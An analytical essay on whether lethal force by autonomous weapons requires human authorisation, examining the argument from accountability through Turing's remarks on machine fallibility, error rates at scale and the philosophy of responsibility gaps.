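# Human authorisation of lethal force and the argument from accountability for machine errors

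## The human in the loop and the argument in outline

In military usage, a human in the loop is a person whose approval a weapon system needs before it can attack a target. The phrase comes from control engineering. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds it in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Generals and legislators have since adopted it, and many people now hold that no weapon should kill unless a human has approved the attack.

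One reason to require human authorisation of lethal force is that intelligent machines make mistakes, and some of those mistakes will kill the wrong people. A machine cannot be held accountable for a death, so a human must be. This argument from accountability is different from the claim that machines err more often than soldiers do, and from the claim that killing by machine degrades the victim.

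No treaty yet requires a human to authorise lethal force. States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have argued over autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 they met in Geneva and, as A News reported, gave their group of experts two more years to work on an instrument, leaving open whether it will be legally binding. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts the requirement among the myths about American policy, since Pentagon officials often cite such a rule but the Pentagon has none. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

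### The steps of an attack

A human can be involved at several stages of an attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the pursuit of an unplanned target into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These can be simplified to five: find, identify, decide, strike and assess.

Finding means that a radar or a camera detects something that might be a target. Identifying means establishing what it is and exactly where it is, and then keeping it in view, because a crew that loses sight of it may have to start again.

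The decision comes next. In Air Force practice, staff check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire) and a list of things the force must not strike. They also estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a suitable weapon and obtain approval to attack. This step can take longer than any other. For the strike itself, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator. During the assessment that follows, sensors record what the weapon hit, and commanders judge whether to attack again.

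A single aircraft can combine several of these steps. If the drone that detects a vehicle also carries the missile, finding and identifying happen almost at once, and the Air Force accepts that the decision and the strike may then follow without a lengthy approval process. Software can take over the whole sequence up to the strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and crashes into what it finds). Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

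### In, on and out of the loop

The human's role matters most between the decision and the strike. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot attack a target until a human approves that attack. With a *human on the loop*, the system attacks by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system selects and attacks targets after someone activates it, and no human can approve or stop the attack. *Authorisation* means a human's approval of a specific attack, without which the attack does not happen.

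Ukraine's Octopus interceptor has a human on the loop. According to The Cipher Brief, it destroys incoming Russian drones under human supervision, but nobody approves each interception. The V2U, if the reports are right, has its human out of the loop. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, is harder to classify. It can run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security points out that the classification depends on how an army chooses to use the machine as well as on what the machine can do.

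An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The term therefore covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of it. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), draws the same boundary and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Usage elsewhere varies. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, illustrates a human on the loop with a rifle that automatically times its shot at a target a human has selected. By the definitions above, that human is in the loop, because the rifle fires only at targets the human has chosen.

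The loop also has no fixed boundaries. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase, uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it closes on the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but merely on it if the loop means managing speed and distance. *Principles into Practice* raises the same problem with an air-to-air missile. The pilot establishes that an aircraft on the radar is hostile and launches the missile, which then picks up the aircraft with its own radar and works out the interception. The pilot is therefore in the loop at launch and out of it during guidance.

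The argument from accountability depends on what the human approved. The relevant loop is one attack on a particular target, which is what the pilot approved. But it is not always clear what counts as a particular target. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is uncertain whether the approval allows the swarm to hunt them down one at a time.

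### Software that only recommends

A *decision-support system* is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the attack decision to a human. One example is Ukraine's Avengers platform, which analyses footage from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, The Cipher Brief reports. People validate the targets and allocate the munitions. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, expects much of the military value of AI to come from this kind of advice to commanders. The human is then in the loop, and the commander who takes the advice is accountable for the result.

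An army that uses AI only for decision support therefore already meets the requirement of human approval, at least on paper. A ban on autonomous weapons would not affect it, and the Pentagon's directive applies only to weapon systems. But the approval may involve little scrutiny at 12,000 targets a week, which is one every fifty seconds, day and night.

Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can be technically similar. The same recognition software can send its result to a screen, where a human approves or refuses the strike, or directly to the missile.

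### The rules of war and the example of the truck

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states that international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, applies to AI as it does to any other means of warfare. The law's rule of *distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, not civilians or their property. Its rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack on a military target if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

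In an invented case, an army is hunting rocket launchers along a desert road. Its drone carries a camera, a missile and software that recognises military vehicles. A truck carrying drilling pipes for a well comes down the road, with a driver and two workers in the cab. From above, a rack of pipes looks much like a rack of launch tubes, and the software labels the truck a rocket launcher.

Suppose first that there is a human in the loop. The picture and the label appear on an operator's screen, and the drone cannot fire until the operator approves. The operator looks at the picture, accepts the label and approves the strike, and the missile kills all three people.

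Now suppose the human is out of the loop. A commander activated the drone that morning and set it to attack rocket launchers on that stretch of road. The software puts the same label on the truck and the drone fires. No human sees the picture or can stop the attack. The commander learns about the truck from the footage afterwards. Such ignorance is normal with autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2022) explains that the weapon triggers a strike when its sensor data fit a generalised "target profile", so the person who activates it may not know what it will hit, when or where.

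The mistake and the deaths are the same in both cases. The truck was a civilian vehicle carrying civilians, whom the rule of distinction exists to protect. The wrong label also distorts any judgement of proportionality, because whoever makes that judgement will weigh the lives of people near the road against the value of destroying a launcher that is not there. The cases differ in whether a human approved this attack on this truck.

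### Accountability, moral responsibility and legal liability

*Accountability* for an act is being liable to explain it to those with the standing to demand an explanation, and to face blame, punishment or a duty to repair. *Moral responsibility* is being a fit target of blame or praise for an act, usually because one knew enough and had control. A person can be morally responsible even if nobody ever demands an explanation. *Legal liability* is exposure to punishment or a duty to pay under whatever law applies.

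These words mean different things, although people often use them interchangeably, and variations on the truck case show the differences. If the operator noticed the pipes and approved the strike anyway, in an army that keeps no records and holds no inquiries, the operator is morally responsible for three deaths, but no one can call the operator to account. If everybody involved took every care, but a statute obliges the state to pay compensation for civilians its forces kill by mistake, the state is liable although nobody did anything blameworthy. A defence minister might have to explain the strike to parliament and resign over it without ever having heard of the drone.

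Criminal liability is usually closer to moral responsibility than a duty to compensate is, because serious crimes generally require a guilty mind (*mens rea*). A machine has none, and *Warfare* traces the worry about an "accountability gap" to this, since criminal law has no guilty mind to attach to a killing that was the machine's act.

The argument requires fair accountability, which depends on moral responsibility. It seems unfair to blame or punish a person who neither knew enough nor had control, even if the families of the dead badly want somebody to answer for the deaths. Philosophers call a wrongful harm a *responsibility gap* when no one can fairly be held responsible for it.

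### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligent machines make mistakes.
2. Lethal force is permissible only if there is someone to hold to account for wrongful deaths.
3. No one can hold a machine to account.
4. If no human authorised the attack, there is no human whom others can fairly hold to account for it.
5. If a human did authorise the attack, others can fairly hold that human to account.

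Therefore, lethal force requires human authorisation.

Each premise has supporters outside philosophy. Premise 1 has support from Alan Turing, who remarked in 1947 that if people expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent. On premise 3, the ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* states that humans, not machines, "remain legally responsible" for decisions to use force. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaigners, told the experts in Geneva that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. That is close to premise 4, although control is a wider idea than approval of a single attack. IBM, as quoted by DiNapoli, expresses the confidence behind premise 5 when it says that human-in-the-loop approaches "help ensure that an actual person is accountable".

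Premises 2, 3 and 4 yield the conclusion. If an attack that no human authorised kills someone wrongfully, no human can fairly be held to account for the death (premise 4), and neither can the machine (premise 3). Premise 2 therefore rules out any attack that no human authorised. The argument assumes that only humans and machines could be held to account, and that a state or a company can answer for a death only through the people in it.

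This derivation does not use Premise 1. The premise explains why the question arises, since a machine that never made mistakes would cause no deaths like those in the truck.

If the argument is sound, it rules out killing with a human on the loop as well as killing with a human out of the loop. A supervisor who watches an autonomous weapon and does not press the stop button has not authorised the attack, because it would have gone ahead with nobody at the screen. The commander who activated the weapon has not authorised that specific attack either. The argument does not imply that authorisation is enough to make an attack permissible. A human can authorise a massacre, and the requirements of distinction and proportionality apply whoever gives the approval.

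Premise 5, that the operator who approves an attack can answer for it, is also absent from the derivation, but without it the requirement would be pointless. Suppose that the operator who approved the strike on the truck was no easier to hold fairly to account than the commander who had merely switched the drone on. Both strikes would then be wrong under premise 2. Human authorisation would still be necessary, but it would not satisfy premise 2, and the argument would count against killing with such machines in any form, approved or not.

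## What Turing said about intelligent machines and mistakes

Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, made the remark behind premise 1 in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. The lecture was mainly about the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) calls the talk the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

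Turing imagined a machine that could alter its own instructions. After running for some time, it might still do useful work, but by methods its programmers had not foreseen, like a pupil who has gone beyond the teacher. He thought people would then have to call the machine intelligent.

He then considered an objection. Logicians had shown that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly tell, for every formula, whether it follows from the system's axioms. A machine built for the job must therefore sometimes fail to answer. The critic argues that a mathematician faced with the same formula would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually, so mathematicians have an ability no machine can have.

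Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". Its designers could let it give occasional wrong answers instead of no answer. He noted that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. Their colleagues overlook these blunders and give them another chance, but a machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Several theorems come close to establishing this, he added, but they don't show how much intelligence a machine could display if nobody expected it to be infallible.

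### Why a machine that always answers must sometimes be wrong

The mathematics is easiest to follow through the related question of whether a program will ever stop. Some programs finish and others run forever. Suppose an engineer claims to have built a machine, H, that takes the text of any program and any input and always correctly predicts whether the program will stop.

1. Use H as a component of a new program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it first runs H to predict what that program would do if given its own text as input.
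2. If H predicts that the program will stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H predicts that the program will run forever, D stops at once.
3. Now give D its own text. H has to predict what D will do.
4. If H predicts that D will stop, D loops forever. If H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. The prediction is wrong either way.

H can avoid the wrong answer only by giving no answer. The proof does not depend on H's speed, its memory or how well it is built. The engineer could add a correction for D, but the corrected H is a new machine, and the same recipe produces a new D that it cannot answer correctly. A machine that answers every such question must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many errors, a list of corrections would fix them all, and the result would be the perfect predictor that the proof rules out.

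The result also applies to the critic's formulas. If a logical system can follow a program step by step and proves only true statements, it can prove that a program stops if and only if the program does stop. A machine that could sort the system's provable formulas from its unprovable ones without error could therefore also predict which programs stop.

An infallible machine, in Turing's sense, never gives a wrong answer. Such machines are possible, but they must leave some questions unanswered, which the critic counts as a lack of intelligence. The theorem shows that a machine that answers every question must sometimes be wrong, but it does not show that every intelligent machine must make mistakes.

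Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, arrive at a similar choice with a different argument. They describe collections of arithmetic problems that a specialised program can always solve if each problem has one fixed wording. People can handle the same problem in many wordings. An AI that tries to do this and always answers will be wrong infinitely often on those same problems, even with unlimited time and memory. It can avoid these errors if it is allowed to answer "I don't know", but an AI that always gave that answer would never be wrong and would be of little use.

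### Mistakes that come from taking shortcuts

Turing also linked intelligence with error for reasons unrelated to unsolvable problems. In his 1945 design for the computer, he wrote that it might display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes", and that its designers could probably make it play very good chess this way. Copeland suggests that he was thinking of heuristic search, in which a program saves time by following rules of thumb that usually work.

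Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* contains a good example of a mistake caused by a clever shortcut. A teacher asks the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, later a great mathematician, to add 15, 18, 21 and so on up to 54. Gauss sees that the numbers rise by equal steps and uses a shortcut to get 483 at once. The teacher might then set several more sums of this type, followed by one that begins 23, 34, 45 and rises by elevens until the ninth number, which is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might miss the change, apply the shortcut and get the wrong total. Duller children, adding one number at a time, would probably not make that mistake.

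Turing repeated the point in a radio talk from about 1951, which Copeland quotes. He said that mathematicians risk error because they can find entirely new methods, and that the same would be true of machines that closely simulated the human mind. "They will make mistakes at times", he predicted, and they might sometimes produce something new and very interesting.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

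In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing argued that people who claim machines cannot make mistakes are confusing two kinds of error. An *error of functioning* is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An *error of conclusion* is a false output, such as a false sentence or equation, and can occur only if people attach a meaning to the machine's output. A machine in perfect working order can still make an error of conclusion, for example by repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

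Turing's more realistic example is a machine that draws general conclusions from particular observations, as scientists do. He expected this method to go wrong occasionally, because the next case may differ from all the earlier ones. He also argued that what a machine has learnt can never be completely certain, because otherwise the machine could not unlearn it.

The software in the desert-road example made an error of conclusion when it extended what it had learnt about rocket launchers to a truck carrying pipes. An engineer who examined the drone afterwards might find every part in working order. If the software had labelled the truck correctly but a damaged circuit had fired the missile anyway, that would have been an error of functioning. Maintenance can prevent a damaged circuit but not a wrong label. The operator who looked at the picture and accepted the label also made an error of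 conclusion.

In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, Thorne draws on a CNN investigation to recount a real case from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An American special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when an official looked more closely and found the mistake. Nothing in the account suggests a technical fault. CNN's sources said such errors were not uncommon in intelligence work.

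### From the remark to human authorisation

Turing's remark can support premise 1 as follows. A weapon that picks out targets in a changing scene needs some intelligence. If error comes with intelligence, better engineering can make the weapon's mistakes rarer but not eliminate them, and some of them will kill the wrong people. An army therefore cannot treat such deaths as a fault that the next version will fix. It needs someone who can answer for them, and a human who authorises each attack seems the obvious candidate.

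This inference is a reconstruction. A brief search found no published author who uses the 1947 remark to argue for human authorisation. The remark appears in other work, such as *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), which is about what mathematical logic can show about the human mind. *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare* (2020) links error directly to accountability. It argues that people can usually trace a soldier's tragic mistake to one or more individuals and hold them responsible, but that this is harder when a robot makes the mistake.

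*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) comes closest to applying Turing's mathematics to a weapon. Passamonti describes an autonomous drone that is about to strike aircraft at a military base when civilians gather beside them. The drone has to reconsider, but no general method can establish in advance whether its moral calculation will ever finish. It might therefore hit the base only because it never reached a new decision. Passamonti concludes that machines of this type cannot be moral agents.

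The conclusion does not follow for weapons, because a deadline solves the practical problem. Engineers can program the drone to abort unless the calculation finishes within a second, so they know that it will stop in time. Turing proved that no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop, but engineers can still establish that a particular program will. Moreover, Passamonti fears that software will give no answer, whereas the software in the truck case promptly gave a wrong one.

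Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, start from Turing's 1938 doctoral work on strengthening a logical system by adding axioms. Adding an axiom is mechanical, but no machine can always judge correctly how to continue the process. By analogy, they argue, AI systems that serve human purposes will always need human judgement from outside. They want this judgement for setting and revising a system's goals, but accept that machines can take over routine checks and execution. On their view, a commander could set the drone's task in the morning and leave the strikes to it, which the argument from accountability forbids.

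### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem is a poor guide to mistakes about targets. It concerns an infinite class of questions, and no single machine can answer all of them correctly. Whether a particular truck carries launch tubes is an ordinary factual question that anyone could settle by walking up to the truck. A digital camera can also produce only a finite number of different pictures, so if each picture had a right answer, a machine could in principle store all the answers.

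If a rack of pipes and a rack of launch tubes can produce exactly the same picture, software that has only the picture must give both trucks the same label, which will be wrong for one of them. Li and colleagues prove more generally that when two cases leave the same record but require different verdicts, no monitor that reads only that record can be right about both. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help, but information from elsewhere does, such as a view from another angle or a report that a drilling crew is working nearby. An operator who sees only the drone's picture has the same limit as the software.

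Such mistakes can come from poor data or from deception, as when an enemy disguises a launcher as a pipe truck or sets up dummy launchers to draw fire. They can also come from unfamiliar settings. Li and colleagues cite research in which systems that performed about equally well on data like their training data behaved differently in tests that simulated real use. Software trained in a region where nobody drills wells may have had no examples of pipe trucks to learn from. Better sensors and broader training can reduce all these errors, and none of them arises because a question is undecidable.

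Turing's theorem also allows a machine to give no answer, and a drone that cannot identify a target can hold fire. This would not have saved the people in the truck if the software assigned its label high confidence, but it means the theorem does not show that armed machines must kill by mistake.

The theorem also does not give an error rate. A machine that is wrong infinitely often may still be wrong very rarely in practice. Bastounis and colleagues give a recipe for writing questions that a given AI will get wrong, but these questions can be slightly longer than the AI's entire program. Shorter ones also exist, but the proof does not establish how often anyone would encounter them. An army choosing a weapon needs to know whether it misidentifies one vehicle in ten or one in ten million, and only testing can establish that.

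Finally, Turing insisted that humans are fallible too, writing in 1950 that "we too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to take much pleasure in a machine's failures. If fallibility were enough to require someone else's approval, the operator who approves a drone's strike would need approval as well, and so would the person who approved the operator. The argument from accountability avoids this regress only because it relies on another difference between humans and machines, which is that a human can answer for a mistake. The law of war does not demand infallibility either. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who campaign for limits on robotic weapons, accepts that the rule of distinction cannot require perfect machines when humans are imperfect. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* adds that the rule allows a responsible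 commander to take some risk of a mistake.

### Turing's plea for fair play

The reconstruction also reverses Turing's purpose, which was to ask people to be more lenient with machines. Estrada (2017), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, reads the passage as a protest against a double standard, under which people judge a machine more severely than a human at the same task. On this reading, fair play means applying the same standard to both. Turing's complaint seems to apply to a rule that forbids machines to attack without human approval because they make mistakes, but lets soldiers who make as many fire on their own judgement.

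But Turing was discussing intelligence tests. A mathematician whose proof fails can try again the next day, and giving a machine the same chance does little harm. When a drone strike kills three people in a truck, the error can't be undone. Estrada also allows that a stricter standard for machines may be justified, as with driverless cars, which people might reasonably expect to be safer than human drivers. A double standard needs a reason, and the claim that no one can hold a machine to account would be such a reason.

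Turing expected machines to become very powerful, but he did not propose human supervision in his 1951 broadcasts either. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes his forecast in one broadcast that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In the other, Turing mentioned switching off the power to keep machines subservient, but added that people would feel greatly humbled even so. Gonçalves reads these passages as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their own standing. Whether or not they are satire, the passages do not support a rule about who should approve an attack.

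### What premise 1 needs

Premise 1 is only that intelligent machines make mistakes, and the ship in the Middle East is better evidence for this than any theorem. Improvements in technology will not necessarily eliminate these mistakes. Turing's remarks about learning from experience support this point better than his remark about infallibility does. Software that recognises vehicles has to apply what it learnt from past examples to new ones, and there is no guarantee that the next truck will resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Engineers can make such errors rare, but they cannot know that the last one has occurred.

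Premise 1 is therefore true, and it does not depend on Turing's authority. But it is too weak to establish that anyone must answer for the mistakes, let alone that the person who answers must have approved the attack.

### Errors at scale

Even a very low error rate produces mistakes if an army uses the software often enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a weapon misidentifies its target in one in 1,000 engagements, and that the engagements are independent. The chance of 1,000 engagements without an error is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 63 per cent.

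| Error rate per engagement | At least one error in 100 | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 per cent | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 per cent | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Li and colleagues use the same formula for AI systems that carry out long chains of tasks. If each step has a probability of at least *p* of being correct, given that all the earlier steps were, then the chance that all *n* steps are correct is at least *p* to the power *n*. This version does not require the steps to be independent. If the error rate after any run of successes is at most 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 engagements is at most about 63 per cent.

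Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because every drone of one type may carry the same software. If one drone misidentifies pipe trucks, the others probably will too. The average number of errors in 1,000 engagements is still one, but the errors will tend to cluster. A force might fight for months without a mistake, then destroy several harmless trucks in a week after moving to a district where crews are drilling wells.

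Ukraine's Avengers platform can make up to 12,000 identifications a week. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, about twelve of those would be wrong, though people check them before anyone fires. Human soldiers with the same error rate would make as many mistakes over the same number of decisions, and machines may make fewer. But software also lets an army attack more often. An army that cuts its error rate to a tenth and carries out ten times as many attacks should expect the same number of mistakes as before.

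## Why someone must answer for a wrongful death, and why a machine cannot

Premise 2 is that lethal force is permissible only if there is someone to hold to account for wrongful deaths. People may want this out of respect for the dead, to deter others from carelessness, to punish whoever did wrong, or to give the family an explanation and some kind of repair. A state or an army could serve some of these purposes without singling out any individual. But a rule that a human must authorise each attack makes little sense unless an individual has to answer for the attack.

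### Respect for the dead

The best-known defence of premise 2 is *Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. He argues that an army fights justly only if someone can be morally and legally responsible for the deaths it causes, especially civilian deaths. In his view, accepting this responsibility is the least respect that people owe an enemy, and an army that kills without it treats its enemies "like vermin". He holds that grieving relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Sparrow adds that the rule of distinction governs whom attackers may target, so it cannot be used to guide or condemn an attack unless there is an attacker it applies to.

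Unlike premise 2, Sparrow's condition covers enemy soldiers as well as people killed wrongfully, and it allows exceptions. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes no one can justly be blamed. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold individuals responsible. Anti-personnel mines are an example, since whoever lays a mine does not decide who will step on it.

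This kind of respect seems to require an individual, because someone has to take responsibility for the decision to kill. But it is unclear how much an argument from such respect can support. In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If a commander is only using the robot to kill, whether this shows disrespect depends on convention, though he thinks a convention is enough to justify a ban. A published reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in this way. Artillery is a hard case for Sparrow, since a crew that shells a map reference may know nothing about the people there.

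### Deterrence, punishment and repair

*Mind the Gap* (2015), published by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, discusses the legal purposes of accountability. One is deterrence. People who expect consequences have a reason to take care, and offences tend to fall as consequences become more certain. An operator who knows that an inquiry will follow a bad strike has a reason to look twice at a rack of pipes.

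But deterrence can also work on institutions. Human Rights Watch accepts that holding a state responsible may change its conduct, and the army, not the operator, decides on the training, the sensors and the time allowed for each decision. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), by the lawyer Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, examines American air strikes that killed civilians by mistake. In the part on reform, to which Khan, as a reporter, did not contribute, Hathaway argues that more criminal liability for individuals will not reduce errors that come from faulty systems, and that a legal duty on states to correct those systems would do more. If that is right, deterrence is a weak reason for insisting that an individual be held responsible.

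On the view Human Rights Watch adopts, a wrongful killing conveys that the victim's rights were not important enough to respect, and punishing the offender publicly contradicts this. Punishment also keeps people from blaming a whole nation, which can lead to revenge. No one can imprison a state, and taxpayers who had no part in the killing would pay its fines. Punishment therefore requires an individual who did something to deserve it.

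A state can compensate a family even if no one was at fault, as some governments do for people injured by vaccines. Human Rights Watch considers such a scheme for autonomous weapons, under which relatives would have to prove only the harm. It doubts that many governments would agree to one. It also argues that compensation without fault is no substitute for accountability, because it does not assign blame or recognise the victim as someone who was wronged. This last objection is fair if the family gets only money, but a state can also admit that it did wrong and publish what happened.

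An institution can also provide much of the explanation, such as which camera recorded the truck, what label the software gave it and who received the picture. But only the person who decided to fire can tell the family why. The case for making an individual answer for the death therefore rests mainly on punishment and on the wish to hear a person's reasons, which is also part of what Sparrow means by respect.

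### What is lost when nobody can be charged or sued

Human Rights Watch points out that an autonomous weapon could attack civilians without the guilty mind that a crime requires. If no human intended the attack or knew it would happen, there may be no crime for a court to try. Crootof's *War torts* lists events that could happen this way, such as the sinking of a cruise ship or the downing of a passenger jet. The victims' families would learn that the deaths were avoidable and that no court would condemn anyone for them. People who later used such weapons would also have less reason to fear punishment.

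Human Rights Watch also expects lawsuits to fail. It concentrates on the United States, where claimants generally have better prospects than elsewhere. The American government is immune from suits over combat, acts committed abroad and policy choices, which would probably include its choice of weapons. Manufacturers share much of this immunity. Even if a manufacturer could be sued, the families would have to show that the weapon was defective. A civilian death does not prove a defect, since the law of war permits some civilian deaths and the software may have worked as its designers intended. The relatives of the men in the truck would also have to pay for a foreign lawsuit and find experts to examine software that the government might keep secret.

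These obstacles to lawsuits are a weak reason to require human authorisation, because they also exist when humans approve the attack. Human Rights Watch's own example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. People on the ship decided to fire, yet the United States and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon were both immune from lawsuits by the passengers' heirs. Human authorisation might still give a prosecutor someone to charge, so the argument from accountability has to rely on *Mind the Gap*'s argument about criminal liability.

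### Whether anyone may delegate the authority to kill

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and a co-founder of ICRAC, argues more directly for requiring human authorisation in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). His argument concerns who may decide to kill, not what should happen after a mistake.

1. In an army, authority to use force passes down from the commander-in-chief to the private, and at every level a responsible human holds both the authority and the responsibility that goes with it.
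2. Commanders have a duty to determine whether force is appropriate. They may transfer this duty only to another responsible human, whose conduct they must then oversee.
3. An autonomous weapon is not a responsible human.
4. Therefore no one may delegate the authority to kill to an autonomous weapon, and a human must make an informed decision about each use of lethal force.

Asaro supports this with a comparison to the courts. Due process gives a defendant the right to question a rule or how a court applies it, and to appeal to human understanding. A computer that reached verdicts could not provide this, however well it performed. Asaro holds that a weapon would likewise need human review, even if it were measurably better than people at telling civilians from combatants. He says an army with such software should use it to advise soldiers.

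Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two lawyers who oppose a ban, had already written that people either accept a moral principle of this kind or do not. Asaro answers that the principle is implicit in existing law. The rule of proportionality, for example, obliges the attacker to weigh lives against military objectives without supplying fixed values for either. Asaro thinks that only a human can carry out that obligation.

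The comparison with courts is weak in one respect, because the men in the truck get no hearing even when a human operator approves the strike. The main difficulty, though, is deciding what counts as delegation. A gunner who fires a shell doesn't delegate authority to the shell. Asaro would say that a drone is different because it selects the target, so nobody has decided whether force against this particular truck is appropriate. That is persuasive for a weapon that searches a wide area for anything resembling a launcher, but less so for a missile that can attack only the one ship its crew has described to it. If the argument succeeds, it makes premise 4 unnecessary, because it forbids the attack even if a commander can fairly answer for it.

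### Deaths for which nobody is punished

The law of war already accepts many civilian deaths for which no one can be punished. A proportionate attack may lawfully kill bystanders. Honest mistakes are not usually crimes either, because the war crimes that concern decisions to attack almost always depend on the attacker's conduct, not the result, as *The conduct of hostilities, attack effects, and criminal accountability* (2024) explains.

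Hathaway and Khan describe three American strikes of this kind. In October 2015 a gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 patients and staff of Médecins Sans Frontières. In 2019 air strikes at Baghuz in Syria killed dozens of women and children. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military disciplined sixteen people over Kunduz but found that no one had committed a war crime. Hathaway and Khan also examined the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that mistakes were far more common than people generally acknowledge. They write that in cases like these "no one is generally held responsible".

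Humans decided on all three strikes. If premise 2 meant that somebody must be punished for every wrongful death, it would condemn most modern air campaigns, whoever approved the attacks. A critic can add that some operators take every reasonable precaution and still kill the wrong people, and that it would be unfair to blame them. Such deaths leave a responsibility gap even with a human in the loop, yet few people conclude that human soldiers may not fight.

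Defenders of premise 2 can reply that many of these mistakes are not innocent. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, argue that talk of "honest errors" wrongly excuses the people involved in American drone strikes. According to Hathaway and Khan, several international courts have accepted recklessness, roughly consciously taking an unjustified risk, as enough for criminal intent. That would cover some of the deaths that officials call mistakes. *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016), a lawyer's analysis, judged the killings accidental but either reckless or negligent. So when nobody goes to prison, someone may still have been to blame but never prosecuted.

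This reply does not cover mistakes that are blameless. For those, the better answer is that accountability includes having to explain a decision, and an inquiry can question the person who made it. After Kunduz, investigators established that the insurgents were in a different building and that the aircrew did not know they were firing on a hospital. An inquiry into the truck strike could ask the operator whether the pipes were visible, how long the decision took and whether anyone had checked for drilling crews in the area. The answers would help investigators judge whether the operator was careless or unlucky. If the drone fired with its human out of the loop, investigators could read its records and ask the commander why it was switched on that morning, but they would have nobody to ask why it attacked this truck.

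Premise 2 is therefore easier to defend if it requires a person who must account for the decision, and whom others may blame if the account is bad. It need not require that someone be guilty for every death. This reading also fits Sparrow's allowance for accidents. But it makes premise 4 harder to defend, because the commander who activated the drone can also be required to account for that decision.

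The reply also assumes that somebody holds a serious inquiry. At Baghuz, the ground unit that had ordered the strike also assessed the civilian casualties, and the public did not learn of the incident for two years. A policy brief, *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, warns that having humans somewhere "in the loop" does not guarantee accountability. Human authorisation provides a witness and a possible defendant, but it does not provide an investigator willing to question them.

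### Why punishing a machine is said to fail

Premise 3 is that no one can hold a machine to account. Sparrow defends it by arguing that anyone morally responsible for an act must also be a fit target of punishment or reward. If people cannot imagine punishing a machine, it makes no sense to call it guilty.

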